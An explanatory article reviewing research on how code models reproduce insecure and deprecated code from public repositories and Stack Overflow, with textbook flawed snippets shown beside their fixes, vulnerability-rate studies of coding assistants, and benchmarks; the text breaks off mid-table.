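# Insecure and deprecated code patterns that code models copy from public repositories

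## What does it mean for a code model to copy a bad pattern?

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or explains source code. Some suggest the next lines in an editor, while others work as coding agents, with tools to read, edit and run a project's code. Both kinds learned to program largely from public code, mainly GitHub repositories and snippets in forum answers. Much of that code is sound, but some has security holes, relies on cryptography that attackers can now break, or calls library functions that their maintainers have since withdrawn. Code models can reproduce all of these problems.

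### Likely code and safe code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. Before release, it learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text and code. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next.

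Suppose that at some point in a program, 70% of the programmers in the corpus wrote an unsafe line and 30% wrote the safe one. If the model gives the unsafe line probability q, its average loss there is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. The best predictor therefore matches how often each line appears in the corpus, whether or not the line is safe. If the model samples from those probabilities, it writes the unsafe line about 70% of the time. If it always picks the likelier line, it writes the unsafe one every time, which is more often than the programmers did.

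The training loss does not measure whether code is safe. The code a model is most likely to produce is safe only where most programmers wrote safe code in similar contexts before the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends.

The arithmetic describes only raw prediction. Laboratories then train their models further on selected examples and human preferences, which shifts the probabilities. The model also predicts from its context, such as the prompt and the files it has read. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and of generated code. It treats the corpus as one of several causes of defects, along with the model's architecture, its later training, the prompt and the way the system picks tokens. The review found few studies that change one property of the training data and hold everything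 else fixed.

### Three flawed snippets

Code that was wrong from the start is the simplest case. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a web shop written in Python might look up a customer's orders like this:

```python
# flawed: whatever the visitor typed becomes part of the command
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user + "' AND product = '" + typed + "'"
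db.execute(query)

# corrected: the database receives the values separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?", (user, typed))
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the search box closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now holds for every row, and the visitor gets everybody's orders. *CWE-89*, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, describes this attack and a worse one, in which the visitor adds a command that deletes the table's contents. The corrected line sends the values separately from the command, so the database treats an apostrophe in a value as ordinary text.

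The flawed version is popular because joining strings is among the first things a beginner learns, and the query returns the right rows for nearly every input the programmer would think to try. But it breaks on the name O'Reilly, which MITRE uses to show that harmless input can contain the dangerous character, an apostrophe.

Other code was once acceptable but is now broken. Websites should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length string that a program can easily compute from the password but cannot turn back into it.

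```python
# flawed
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

# corrected, with the argon2-cffi package
stored = argon2.PasswordHasher().hash(password)
```

MD5 is a hash function from the early 1990s that is too fast for storing passwords safely. A thief with a stolen database can quickly hash many guesses until one matches. The flawed line also adds no salt (random text, different for each user), so two people with the same password get the same hash, and one table of precomputed hashes exposes both. GCVE's *CWE-916*, a page in a public vulnerability database, recommends an adaptive function, which lets the site increase the time or memory each hash takes as computers improve. Argon2id is such a function, and *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* (2026) reports that it is the main recommendation of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers. Programmers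 still use MD5 because it comes with the language, takes one line of code and appeared in web tutorials for years.

Cryptographic misuse means using a cipher, hash, key or mode in a way that defeats its purpose. The function itself isn't necessarily the problem. For example, MD5 is still adequate for detecting accidental damage to a file during transfer.

It is hard to say when such code became bad practice. Specialists objected to unsalted hashes long before ordinary web programmers stopped using them. The change is easier to trace in the number of rounds used by PBKDF2, an older password function that repeats a hash many times. The 1993 specification set 1,000 rounds, according to a GCVE record about a library that ran only one by default. The same record recommends at least 250,000, and the 2026 guide recommends at least 600,000. A programmer who copied the 1993 figure when it was current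 was following good advice.

Then there is code that still works although its maintainers have withdrawn it. A library offers its functions through an application programming interface, or API, and a deprecated API is a library function that its maintainers advise against using and have usually replaced. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had a function for least-squares problems, which ask for the X that brings A times X as close as possible to B:

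```python
# flawed: deprecated in PyTorch 1.9
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]

# corrected
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution
```

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` itself in June 2021. Existing programs kept working at first. According to the commit text, which SemanticDiff's *Deprecate torch.lstsq* reproduces, the function stayed in place and warned once when a program called it. PyTorch removed it sixteen months later, in version 1.13 (October 2022), so a line that calls it fails on any current version.

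Replacing `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` requires more than renaming the call because, according to PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* documentation, the new function takes its arguments in the opposite order. Since A and B have the same number of rows, `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` can run without an error and return the solution to a different problem. A model that has learned the new name but kept the old argument order could make this mistake, which would be harder to notice than a crash.

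Public code is full of the old call partly because PyTorch's own documentation taught it with a worked example, and partly because people rarely update old code. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated API uses. Forum answers also go out of date. In the thread *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a user reports that PyTorch has no such function, and the reply is to install the latest stable release. That was right when the function was new, but the maintainers have since removed it, so the advice no longer works. Another thread, *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results*, gives the current advice, so training data that includes both threads contains opposite answers.

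Real flaws do not always fit into just one of these groups. The C function `getpw()`, an example of an obsolete function in MITRE's *CWE-477*, was dangerous from the start because it could write past the end of the memory given to it, and it was later withdrawn for that reason. A Java text constructor in the same entry fell out of use only because character encodings had changed. MITRE therefore classes obsolete functions as an indirect weakness, because the old call may do no harm itself but suggests that nobody has maintained the surrounding code. That inference suits code written by people, but a model can write a deprecated call in a new file, where it is a sign of old training data or old neighbouring code rather than neglect.

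The training cutoff affects insecure and deprecated patterns differently. Public code has contained both safe and unsafe SQL queries for decades, so a model has had ample opportunity to learn the difference. But a model whose training data ended in 2020 could have learned `torch.lstsq` only as the recommended function, however carefully its developers chose the data.

### Three meanings of "copy"

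People say that models "copy" bad code, and they can mean quite different things by it.

In the narrowest sense, copying means that the model outputs, word for word, a file or a long stretch of one from its training corpus. This is the only kind of copying that someone with access to the corpus could trace to its source by searching for the text.

More often the model reproduces a common habit. He and colleagues illustrate this with two short Python programs, one standing for training data and one for a model's output. The first fetches the weather and the second a share price, so the second is not a copy of the first, but both load `urllib2`, a module that exists only in Python 2. The programs were constructed for illustration and could not run on any version of Python, because both also use a way of formatting text introduced in Python 3.6. They still illustrate how habits from different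 periods can end up in one piece of code. A habit has no single source file, and He and colleagues point out that where developers do not disclose their training data, nobody can reliably trace an output back to its origins.

The third meaning is imitation of the current project. If the files in the model's context join strings to build SQL queries, the model is likely to do the same, whatever other projects do. To test this, Wang and colleagues collected real functions that call either a deprecated API or its replacement, cut each one off just before the call, and asked seven models to continue. The models' use of deprecated APIs differed significantly between the two groups of functions, which they attribute to the different code before the call. A cleaner training corpus would not by itself prevent this copying, because programmers usually want an assistant to match the surrounding code.

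### The two catalogues

Researchers who count such flaws take most of their names for them from two public catalogues. MITRE maintains one of these, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type of flaw a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, the attack on the joined query above; CWE-916 is a password hash that takes too little effort to crack; and CWE-477 is the use of an obsolete function.

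The other catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists publicly registered flaws in particular pieces of software. For instance, CVE-2018-17890 covers NUUO CMS in all versions up to 3.1, where outdated components could let an attacker run their own code. The *CWE-477* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists this flaw in the class of obsolete functions. CIRCL lists 28,532 records under another class, CWE-89, though the list includes GitHub's own advisories and so may count some flaws twice.

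Newly generated code normally has no CVE number because nobody has released it or registered a flaw in it. Studies of code models therefore mostly count weakness classes, often with a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review since extended to January 2026, gathers 21 studies that identify specific flaws in generated code. Injection flaws, the family that includes CWE-89, appeared in 17 of them. The review does not compare rates across studies because the tasks and test set-ups differed too much.

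CWE labels can overlap. The record about the library that ran a single round of hashing is labeled both CWE-916 and CWE-328, the class for weak hashes. Two studies could therefore find the same MD5 line and report it under different CWE numbers.

### The reviewer

Software teams have long had a second person review changes before release, and a language model can now do this. In self-review, a model reviews code it wrote; in cross-model review, a different model reviews it. Basic and Giaretta note that language models both overlook real vulnerabilities and report ones that do not exist. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of flawed pieces of code in which it does not name the flaw, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound pieces in which it reports a flaw.

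A reviewer that objects to every use of MD5 will raise a false alarm when the code only uses it as a checksum to detect damaged files. A reviewer whose training cutoff falls before June 2021 cannot have learned from its training data that `torch.lstsq` is deprecated, and will miss it unless someone supplies the current documentation. Missing a SQL query built by joining strings is harder to excuse, because the weakness is old and the fix is well documented. A reviewer that misses one more likely failed to recognize that the joined value comes from a visitor.

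A flaw that a reviewing model misses does little harm if somebody else still reads the code. But when a team releases one model's code on another model's approval, nobody else reads it, and a flaw that both models accept goes unnoticed. How often that happens depends on the reviewer's miss rate and on whether the misses are correlated, meaning that both models miss the same flaws more often than they would by chance. Correlated misses are a reasonable worry when both models learned from the same public code.

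## How much flawed code do public repositories and forum answers hold?

Nobody has read all the public code that models learn from, so researchers estimate how much of it is flawed. Some count the files that somebody later fixed, while others read a small sample by hand or run a static analyser over a larger one. The estimates range from about 3% of files in a training corpus to more than half of the cryptographic code in a sample from GitHub, largely because the researchers counted different things in different code.

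### Files that somebody later fixed

The BigCode project assembled The Stack v2, a public corpus for training code models. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked almost 600 million of its files against the history of nearly all open-source software.

Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for buggy and vulnerable files in The Stack v2 without reading the files themselves. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, computes a hash of every version of every file, so identical files share a hash and changing a single character gives a new one. The Stack v2 lists these hashes, and Jahanshahi and Mockus looked them up in World of Code, a research archive with about 45 times as many file versions. The archive also holds commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, each with a date and a short message from the programmer. Whenever a commit changed a file, the archive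 links the old version's hash to the new one's. If The Stack v2 contains the old version, the link shows that a newer one exists, even if the change happened in a different project. A program then searched the commit messages. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted the old version as buggy if the message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "patch", "error" or "problem", and as vulnerable if it contained a CVE number.

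In a random sample, 17.3% of the files had a newer version somewhere, and fixes accounted for 17.3% of updated files. Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 3% of the corpus, some 17 million files, has a bug that somebody has already fixed. The estimate is rough because the first share comes from a sample of files and the second from a sample of commits, where a file that many projects changed is more likely to appear. The median update dates from June 2020, about four years before The Stack v2 came out.

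BigCode also offers a smaller version of about 87 million files, from which it removed near-duplicates and files that failed quality rules. Of these files, 10.2% had a newer version, and 14.4% of those newer versions were fixes, which is about 1.5% of all the files. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched this whole dataset for CVE numbers and found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, whose later fixes named 6,947 different CVEs. The share is small partly because flaws in small projects, such as a SQL query built by joining strings in a student's practice code, rarely receive CVE numbers.

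Searching commit messages for keywords produces errors in both directions. Programmers also write "fix" when they correct a typo and "issue" when they refer to any ticket. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 random commits by hand and found three that were not clearly bug fixes, but with so few commits the true share could be from about 3% to 38%. Because the message covers the whole commit, if a programmer fixes one file and tidies forty others, the method counts all forty-one old versions as buggy. A commit that names a CVE may only raise a library's version number, in which case the old file never contained the vulnerable code and only named the library version that did.

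The method also misses flaws. Some programmers fix a bug under the message "update", and some fix a vulnerability without mentioning its CVE. More importantly, 58% of the files are first versions that nobody changed, so the method would not count an unsalted MD5 password hash in one of them as a flaw. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone used these files, since heavily used code rarely works perfectly at first, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. The 3% is therefore an estimate of bugs that people noticed and described, most of them unrelated to security, and a poor measure of how much of the corpus is unsafe. Jahanshahi and Mockus also assume, without testing, that models reproduce these bugs.

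### Cryptographic calls on GitHub

Reading code by hand finds flaws that nobody has fixed, but only in small samples. In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) collected 213 call sequences from 42 Java projects. A call sequence is the library functions a program calls, in order, to do one job. For example, to encrypt text with a password, a program generates a random salt, derives a key from the password and salt, sets up the cipher and runs it.

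They checked the sequences mainly against CrySL, a language in which cryptography experts write rules for each Java class, such as which calls must come first and which values must be random. Other rules came from the research literature and a benchmark of API misuse. They found usable rules for 206 of the sequences, corrected those sequences by hand where necessary, and compared each original with its corrected version. 83 needed no change, and the other 59.7% had at least one misuse.

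The 59.7% counts every sequence with at least one misuse of any severity, so it is not the share of sequences that an attacker could break. The most common misuse was an unmet requirement, such as setting up a cipher without first generating a proper key. Another was relying on unsafe defaults. A Java program that specifies only the cipher "AES" normally gets AES in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of text to identical blocks of output, revealing patterns. Converting text to bytes without naming the encoding was equally common. That can make a data check fail when nothing is wrong, but Tony and colleagues consider it less severe because it does not currently lead to serious attacks.

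The figure also depends on whether a study counts projects or sequences. Tony and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least one misuse in 72% of the GitHub projects it analyzed, but a project can contain many sequences, and one misuse is enough for it to be counted. Their own sample is small and includes only projects with readable documentation comments, which may be better maintained than most.

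Cryptographic code is also rare. Tony and colleagues found that only about 2% of 10,000 Java call sequences used to test an older code model involved the cryptographic classes they were studying. If half of such a small share misused those classes, the overall rate of flawed code in a corpus would barely change. But a model that has to write encryption code would have few other examples to learn from.

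### From forum answers to apps and repositories

Programmers paste snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow into their projects, so a flawed snippet can enter a training corpus from the forum and again from GitHub. Most of the studies that traced this copying used data from 2016 to 2018.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, collected every snippet in the site's Android posts that called a security library. They labeled 1,360 of them by hand and trained a classifier to sort all 3,834 distinct snippets, of which 30% were classified as insecure. In its best test run, the classifier correctly identified 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. They then searched for copies of the snippets in 1.3 million free apps from Google Play.

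They found security-related snippets from the forum in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. Most of this comes from a single snippet, which appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 affected apps. It concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. An app is supposed to check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, and Java lets programmers replace that check with their own:

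```java
// flawed: an empty check accepts every certificate
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) {}
```

The method should raise an error when a certificate is invalid. An empty version never does, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read the traffic. Programmers paste it in because it makes a connection error go away. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those studied.

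More apps matched code from Stack Overflow questions (198,347) than from answers (40,786). Code posted in a question often already exists in the poster's own project, so the app and the post may both have copied it from an older source. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully prove the code came from Stack Overflow.

Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, looked for copies in GitHub repositories instead. They started with 72,483 snippets from answers that GitHub files link to, but only 2,056 were distinct, because their dataset stores a snippet again each time somebody edits the post. Three reviewers read all 2,056 and, after a second round, settled on 99 vulnerable snippets, about 5% of the total. Their first judgments agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement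 and 0 is chance), so a larger group discussed the cases and voted.

The abstract of Verdi and colleagues' paper reports that 2,859 GitHub projects reused the 99 snippets, but the body shows that 2,859 is the number of links from GitHub files to the 69 answers that contain the snippets. A programmer can link to an answer without copying the flawed part, or after correcting it. When Verdi and colleagues searched for telltale pieces of the code itself, they found 287 files that might contain the flaw, using a method that was right about 79% of the time. Because they started from the links, they missed programmers who copied without linking, which about half of the programmers in an earlier survey admitted to doing.

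### Votes do not separate safe answers from unsafe ones

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied Java security snippets that appeared more than once on Stack Overflow and labeled the answers containing them by hand. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure, and the share was 70% for TLS. Answers that the asker had accepted were no better, with 239 of 536 (45%) insecure.

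Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones (14 against 5) and about twice as many views, but these averages exaggerate the difference, probably because a few insecure answers were very popular. The difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.97). The difference in views was significant but tiny. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure answer, the insecure one would have more views roughly 55% of the time. The study therefore does not show that readers prefer insecure code, but it does show that they cannot rely on views and votes to avoid it.

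Even explicit warnings did not seem to deter copying. In the 2017 app study, Fischer and colleagues found that snippets with security warnings in their comments appeared in apps more often than snippets without them, probably because popular snippets attract both copying and comments. The empty certificate check was one of the snippets with warnings.

Several insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 recommended TLS 1.0, whose weaknesses became widely known only later. But MD5's weakness was already known when answers recommending it peaked in 2014, two years after attackers had exploited that weakness in the Flame malware.

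### What changed when researchers repeated the studies

Stack Overflow's users edit old posts and add new ones, so a percentage from 2018 may no longer hold. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies on newer data, and four of them gave significantly different results. These are some of the changes:

| Measure | Original study | Repeat on 2022 data |
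|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets that a static analyser flags | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Flagged snippets that nobody ever revised | 69% | 80.6% |
| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Precision of DICOS, a tool that finds insecure snippets from their edits | 91% | 11% |

It is hard to say whether forum code got better or worse overall. The number of C and C++ snippets with at least five lines grew by 29.5% while the number of flagged ones more than doubled, but Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the analyser, which may detect more. In the Python study, the number of snippets that met the selection rules fell by more than half, so the two percentages describe different collections. DICOS flagged far more posts in the newer data, but roughly nine in ten of its reports were false alarms, which is a good reason to distrust any automatic count of insecure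 snippets that nobody has checked by hand.

The two studies of cryptographic misuse held up best, though Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat them in full because the original classifiers were unavailable. They instead traced 2,370 of the snippets from the 2017 app study to their posts. Between March 2016 and September 2023, users fixed nine of the 687 that the original team had labeled insecure. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few readers know enough cryptography to spot the problem. They could not classify the newer posts, and they did not repeat Verdi and colleagues' C++ study or the 2019 comparison of votes, so their work does not show what those figures would be today.

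### Why popularity and deduplication leave flaws in

People building a training corpus can filter repositories by stars, which users give to projects they like, or by forks, which are copies other programmers make to work on. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that such filters appear ineffective, citing an earlier paper on the code model SantaCoder. Neither they nor Tony and colleagues compared flaw rates in popular and unpopular repositories, so their work does not show how much a filter would help. But a star goes to a whole project, usually because it is useful, and the person giving it has rarely read the code that stores passwords. The forum evidence suggests that votes are a poor guide to security even when they apply to a single snippet.

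Deduplication removes repeated files so that a model does not see the same text thousands of times, which can also reduce the weight of flawed snippets. In their 2019 study, Fischer and colleagues found that 42% of the security-related snippets in their groups of near-copies were insecure. Insecure snippets had slightly more copies on average, so keeping one snippet from each group would lower the share only to about 36%, ignoring the few groups that contained both secure and insecure snippets.

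Those mixed groups show a further difficulty. A flawed snippet and its correction can be so similar that a program treats them as duplicates. One of Verdi and colleagues' examples picks random characters from a list:

```cpp
// flawed: sizeof also counts the hidden end marker
s[i] = alphanum[rand() % sizeof(alphanum)];

// corrected, although rand() is still predictable
s[i] = alphanum[rand() % (sizeof(alphanum) - 1)];
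```

The list has 62 characters and an invisible marker for the end of the text in C++. The flawed line sometimes picks this marker, which cuts the random string short. If two files differ only in this line, a near-duplicate filter is likely to keep only one, and their similarity does not indicate which one is correct.

Deduplication alone may not explain why the smaller Stack v2 collection has a lower share of outdated files than the larger one. Jahanshahi and Mockus expected the smaller collection to be a subset of the larger one, but found that the two overlapped by only 26%.

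### Why old copies outlive the fix

A package manager records the name and version of each library a project uses, so when the maintainers publish a fix, tools can alert every project that depends on the old version. When a programmer copies the code into a project instead, there is no such record, and the project's developers have to find and fix the flaw themselves. Jahanshahi and Mockus call flaws that survive in copies after the original has been patched "orphan vulnerabilities."

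People also copy code from open-source projects into forum answers. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2018) found 153 Java snippets with strong evidence that they were copied from an open-source project. The original had since changed in 100 cases, and 10 of the outdated snippets were buggy. One came from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. An answer from April 2009 included Hadoop's function for displaying file sizes, which could give wrong results when several parts of a program used it at once. Hadoop's developers rewrote the function in February 2013, but the old version was still on the forum in October 2017, and the post had 2,886 views.

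Telling people that their code is outdated or flawed has limited effect. In the same study, 131 of the 201 experienced answerers surveyed had been told that their code was outdated, and a fifth of those rarely or never fixed it. Verdi and colleagues found that 253 of the 287 GitHub files they examined still had the flaw. Their 174 reports to the projects got 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaw, but only two developers had fixed it. Eight kept the code because they did not expect to expose it online, which may be reasonable for their own program but does not protect anyone who copies from it.

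The source of a copied file is often hard to trace. In the larger Stack v2 collection, 15.5% of the files appear in more than one project, and for about two-thirds of these, the source listed in the corpus differs from the project where World of Code first records the file. A maintainer could not rely on the corpus's records to find and warn everyone with an old copy. A corpus can also contain many unpatched copies alongside the patched original, which gives a model trained on it more examples of the old version than of the fix.

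## How often do code assistants write vulnerable code?

Published estimates of how much generated code is vulnerable range from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. Most researchers measure this by giving a model tasks that a careless programmer would solve insecurely and counting how often the model does the same. The result depends heavily on which tasks they choose and what they count as a flaw, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

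### GitHub Copilot and the first measurements

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021. That summer, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested it for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) on 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program whose simplest working completion could contain a particular weakness. They requested 25 completions for each scenario and found that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

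The largest part of the study used MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weakness classes, minus seven that did not suit the method. It had 54 scenarios in C and Python, and 477 of the 1,084 programs (44%) contained the weakness being tested. The C programs were vulnerable more often than the Python ones (50% against 38%), probably because C leaves memory management to the programmer.

The share of vulnerable completions varied far more between scenarios than between languages. In one C scenario, all 24 completions used the pointer returned by `malloc` without checking whether it was null, as it is when the function cannot reserve memory. In a Python scenario where a web page was supposed to redirect visitors only to one approved domain, none of the 18 completions had the weakness being tested. Across the three SQL injection scenarios, 33 of 57 completions were vulnerable.

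Pearce and colleagues checked each program with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, or by hand, and only for the weakness its scenario targeted. If a login page had both an SQL injection and badly stored passwords, only one could count. They also treated a program as safe if Copilot assembled a dangerous query but stopped before sending it to the database. These rules lower the measured rate, but the choice of scenarios raises it, because much everyday code could not contain any of the listed weaknesses. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the code Copilot's users received was vulnerable.

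The result also lacks a human comparison, because nobody gave the same 89 scenarios to programmers. Perry and colleagues (2023) compared people with and without an assistant in a controlled user study. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Perry's study tested people working with the assistants of the time, so it does not show how often a model working alone writes vulnerable code. Ghanem also describes the flaws in Copilot's programs as exploitable, but Pearce and colleagues deliberately left open whether an attacker could use them.

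Another way to avoid artificial tasks is to study code that developers kept. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examines Copilot snippets from real projects for as many weakness classes as possible, rather than one chosen in advance. A review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), cites what appears to be the same study as finding security issues in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets. Developers had presumably rejected some suggestions and edited others before the code reached GitHub, so the figure reflects the joint work of Copilot and its users. One would expect a lower rate than in tasks built to provoke flaws.

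The largest of the older studies covers about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. Tihanyi and colleagues checked them with formal analysis, which reasons mathematically about the inputs a program could receive instead of running it on a few. Ghanem reports that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and that the models differed only slightly and made similar errors. He attributes the similarity to shared training data. That is plausible, but it could also come from the C language, since any model that writes C has to handle the same memory sizes and number limits.

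### Two company reports from 2026

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, regularly tests how securely models write code. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 56% of the security tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%.

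The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) adds that Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last at 50%, and that Veracode tested raw models without security instructions, agents or human review. The article reports four rounds of tests in a year, but Veracode's download page gives the period as four years.

The average hides large differences between types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Average pass rate |
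|---|---|
| Weak cryptographic algorithms | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

In cross-site scripting, a website puts one visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, and another visitor's browser runs it as code. In log injection, an attacker sends text containing a line break to add a false entry to the program's log. The same models would have averaged 85% on a test with equal numbers of SQL and cryptography tasks, and about 14% on one with only cross-site scripting and log injection tasks. Pass rates also differed by programming language, at 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

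Veracode suggests that the gap between vulnerability types exists because a safe SQL query, like the corrected order query of the web shop, is a repeatable pattern that a model can learn, whereas cross-site scripting and log injection depend on where a value comes from and where it goes. For example, whether a program needs to clean a user name before logging it depends partly on who can choose the name and what reads the log, and a short task may not specify either.

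Differences between kinds of model were small. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, averaged 56%, against 51% for the others. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Combining those last two groups could not give the headline average of 56%, so Veracode must have used a different set of models for that figure. Gaps of a point or two between groups deserve little weight.

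*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) reports flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 answers, from 500 prompts given to each of seven models. This is a failure rate, whereas Veracode's 56% is a pass rate. The rates ranged from 48.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Blain and Noiseux are the founder and co-founder of Cobalt AI, and they counted the flaws with their own analyser, COBALT. They chose widely used models that were affordable to test at this scale and left out the same makers' more capable versions.

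The five categories of task, with 100 prompts each, differed much more than the seven models:

| Category | Example of a flaw | Answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | A number grows too large and wraps round to a small one | 87% |
| Memory allocation | A program reserves too little memory | 67% |
| Input handling | SQL injection | 56% |
| Authentication | Weak password hashes | 44% |
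| Cryptography | Weak ciphers, predictable random numbers | 25% |

The headline figure is the simple average of these five numbers. Without the first two categories, which cover number and memory handling, mainly in C and C++, the average would be about 42%, close to what Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot five years earlier. Blain and Noiseux also set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, which makes the results repeatable but can exaggerate the models' common patterns.

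### Who controls n?

Many of the memory findings in *Broken by Default* concern one line of C, which reserves room for n whole numbers:

```c
// flagged
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));

// one way to add the missing check
if (n < 0 || n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An integer of this type normally takes four bytes, so the program requests 4n bytes. Blain and Noiseux check the line with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a formula, to see whether any 32-bit value of n makes the product smaller than n. Z3 finds 1,073,741,825, or 2³⁰ + 1. Four times that is 4,294,967,300, but 32-bit numbers wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296, leaving 4 bytes. The program would reserve space for one integer and then write more than a billion, far past the end of the reserved memory.

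The solver produced such a value for 1,055 of the 3,500 answers (30%), which Blain and Noiseux call formally proven exploitable. In the other flagged answers, nearly 900, COBALT found a suspicious pattern but did not prove it exploitable.

The proof's arithmetic is correct, but it lets n take any value. In a real program, whether anyone can trigger the overflow depends on where n comes from. Nobody can if the function's only caller always passes 10, but a stranger can if n comes from a file they uploaded. Pearce and colleagues used a similar line as an illustration, in a shopping list program that asks the user how many items to expect and multiplies the answer by the size of an item. That code shows that the number comes from outside the program. One of the sample prompts in *Broken by Default* requests only a function that reads n integers and returns them as an array, so neither the model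 nor the analyser has any information about who will call it.

The type of computer matters as well. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, C computes this product in 64 bits, so it does not wrap around. The program then tries to allocate about four gigabytes, and this value of n causes no overflow whether or not the allocation succeeds.

Blain and Noiseux tried to address such doubts by attacking seven flagged answers that they picked as representative. Six attacks produced real faults, including two writes past the end of reserved memory, a request for too much memory, and an SQL injection that extracted every record from a test database. The seventh failed because Python 3.12 blocked it, although the code contained the vulnerable pattern. The attacks show that some of the flagged code is dangerous, at least in a test program where the researchers set n themselves, but seven chosen cases out of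 nearly 2,000 cannot show what share of the others are dangerous.

There is still a case for flagging the line, because a function written for general use should not rely on every future caller being careful. A programmer who pastes it into a file-reading program a year later will probably not remember to add the check. On that view, the 55.8% measures how often models leave out a precaution that the code may one day need. The paper's title and its term "exploitable" claim more than that. The rate also differs greatly between analysers. On a subset of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 64.8%, while the general-purpose tools Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%.

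### Benchmarks that attack the program

Researchers can remove the uncertainty about n by running the whole program and attacking it. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tests models this way. Each model receives the description of a web backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server, and writes all of it. The 392 tasks combine 28 backends with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers start each program in an isolated environment, test whether it works, and then attack it through the same interface that visitors would use. For example, they may plant a file of random text outside the folder that visitors can read, then request it in ways that trick insecure programs. If the program returns the random text, the flaw is real.

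Testing programs by attacking them tends to miss vulnerabilities rather than raise false alarms as a pattern search does. A successful attack is rarely a false alarm, but the tests can't detect vulnerabilities that their attacks don't cover, so the share of programs that survive is an upper limit on the share that are secure. Vero and colleagues tested 11 models and concluded that even the leading ones rarely wrote backends that were both correct and secure.

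von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, worked on two weaknesses of such benchmarks. People need hours to write the attacks for a single task, and once a benchmark is public, its tasks can end up in the training corpora of later models. They had GPT-5 invent new backends and write the tests and attacks for them, at an average cost of under four dollars per backend. The pipeline keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. To check the quality, they also had it write attacks for the original BaxBench backends and read all 71 of these by hand. One was unsound.

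The 40 new backends form a benchmark called AutoBaxBench, on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best among the models tested, the newest of which date from late 2025:

| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Works correctly | Works correctly and survives the attacks |
|---|---|---|
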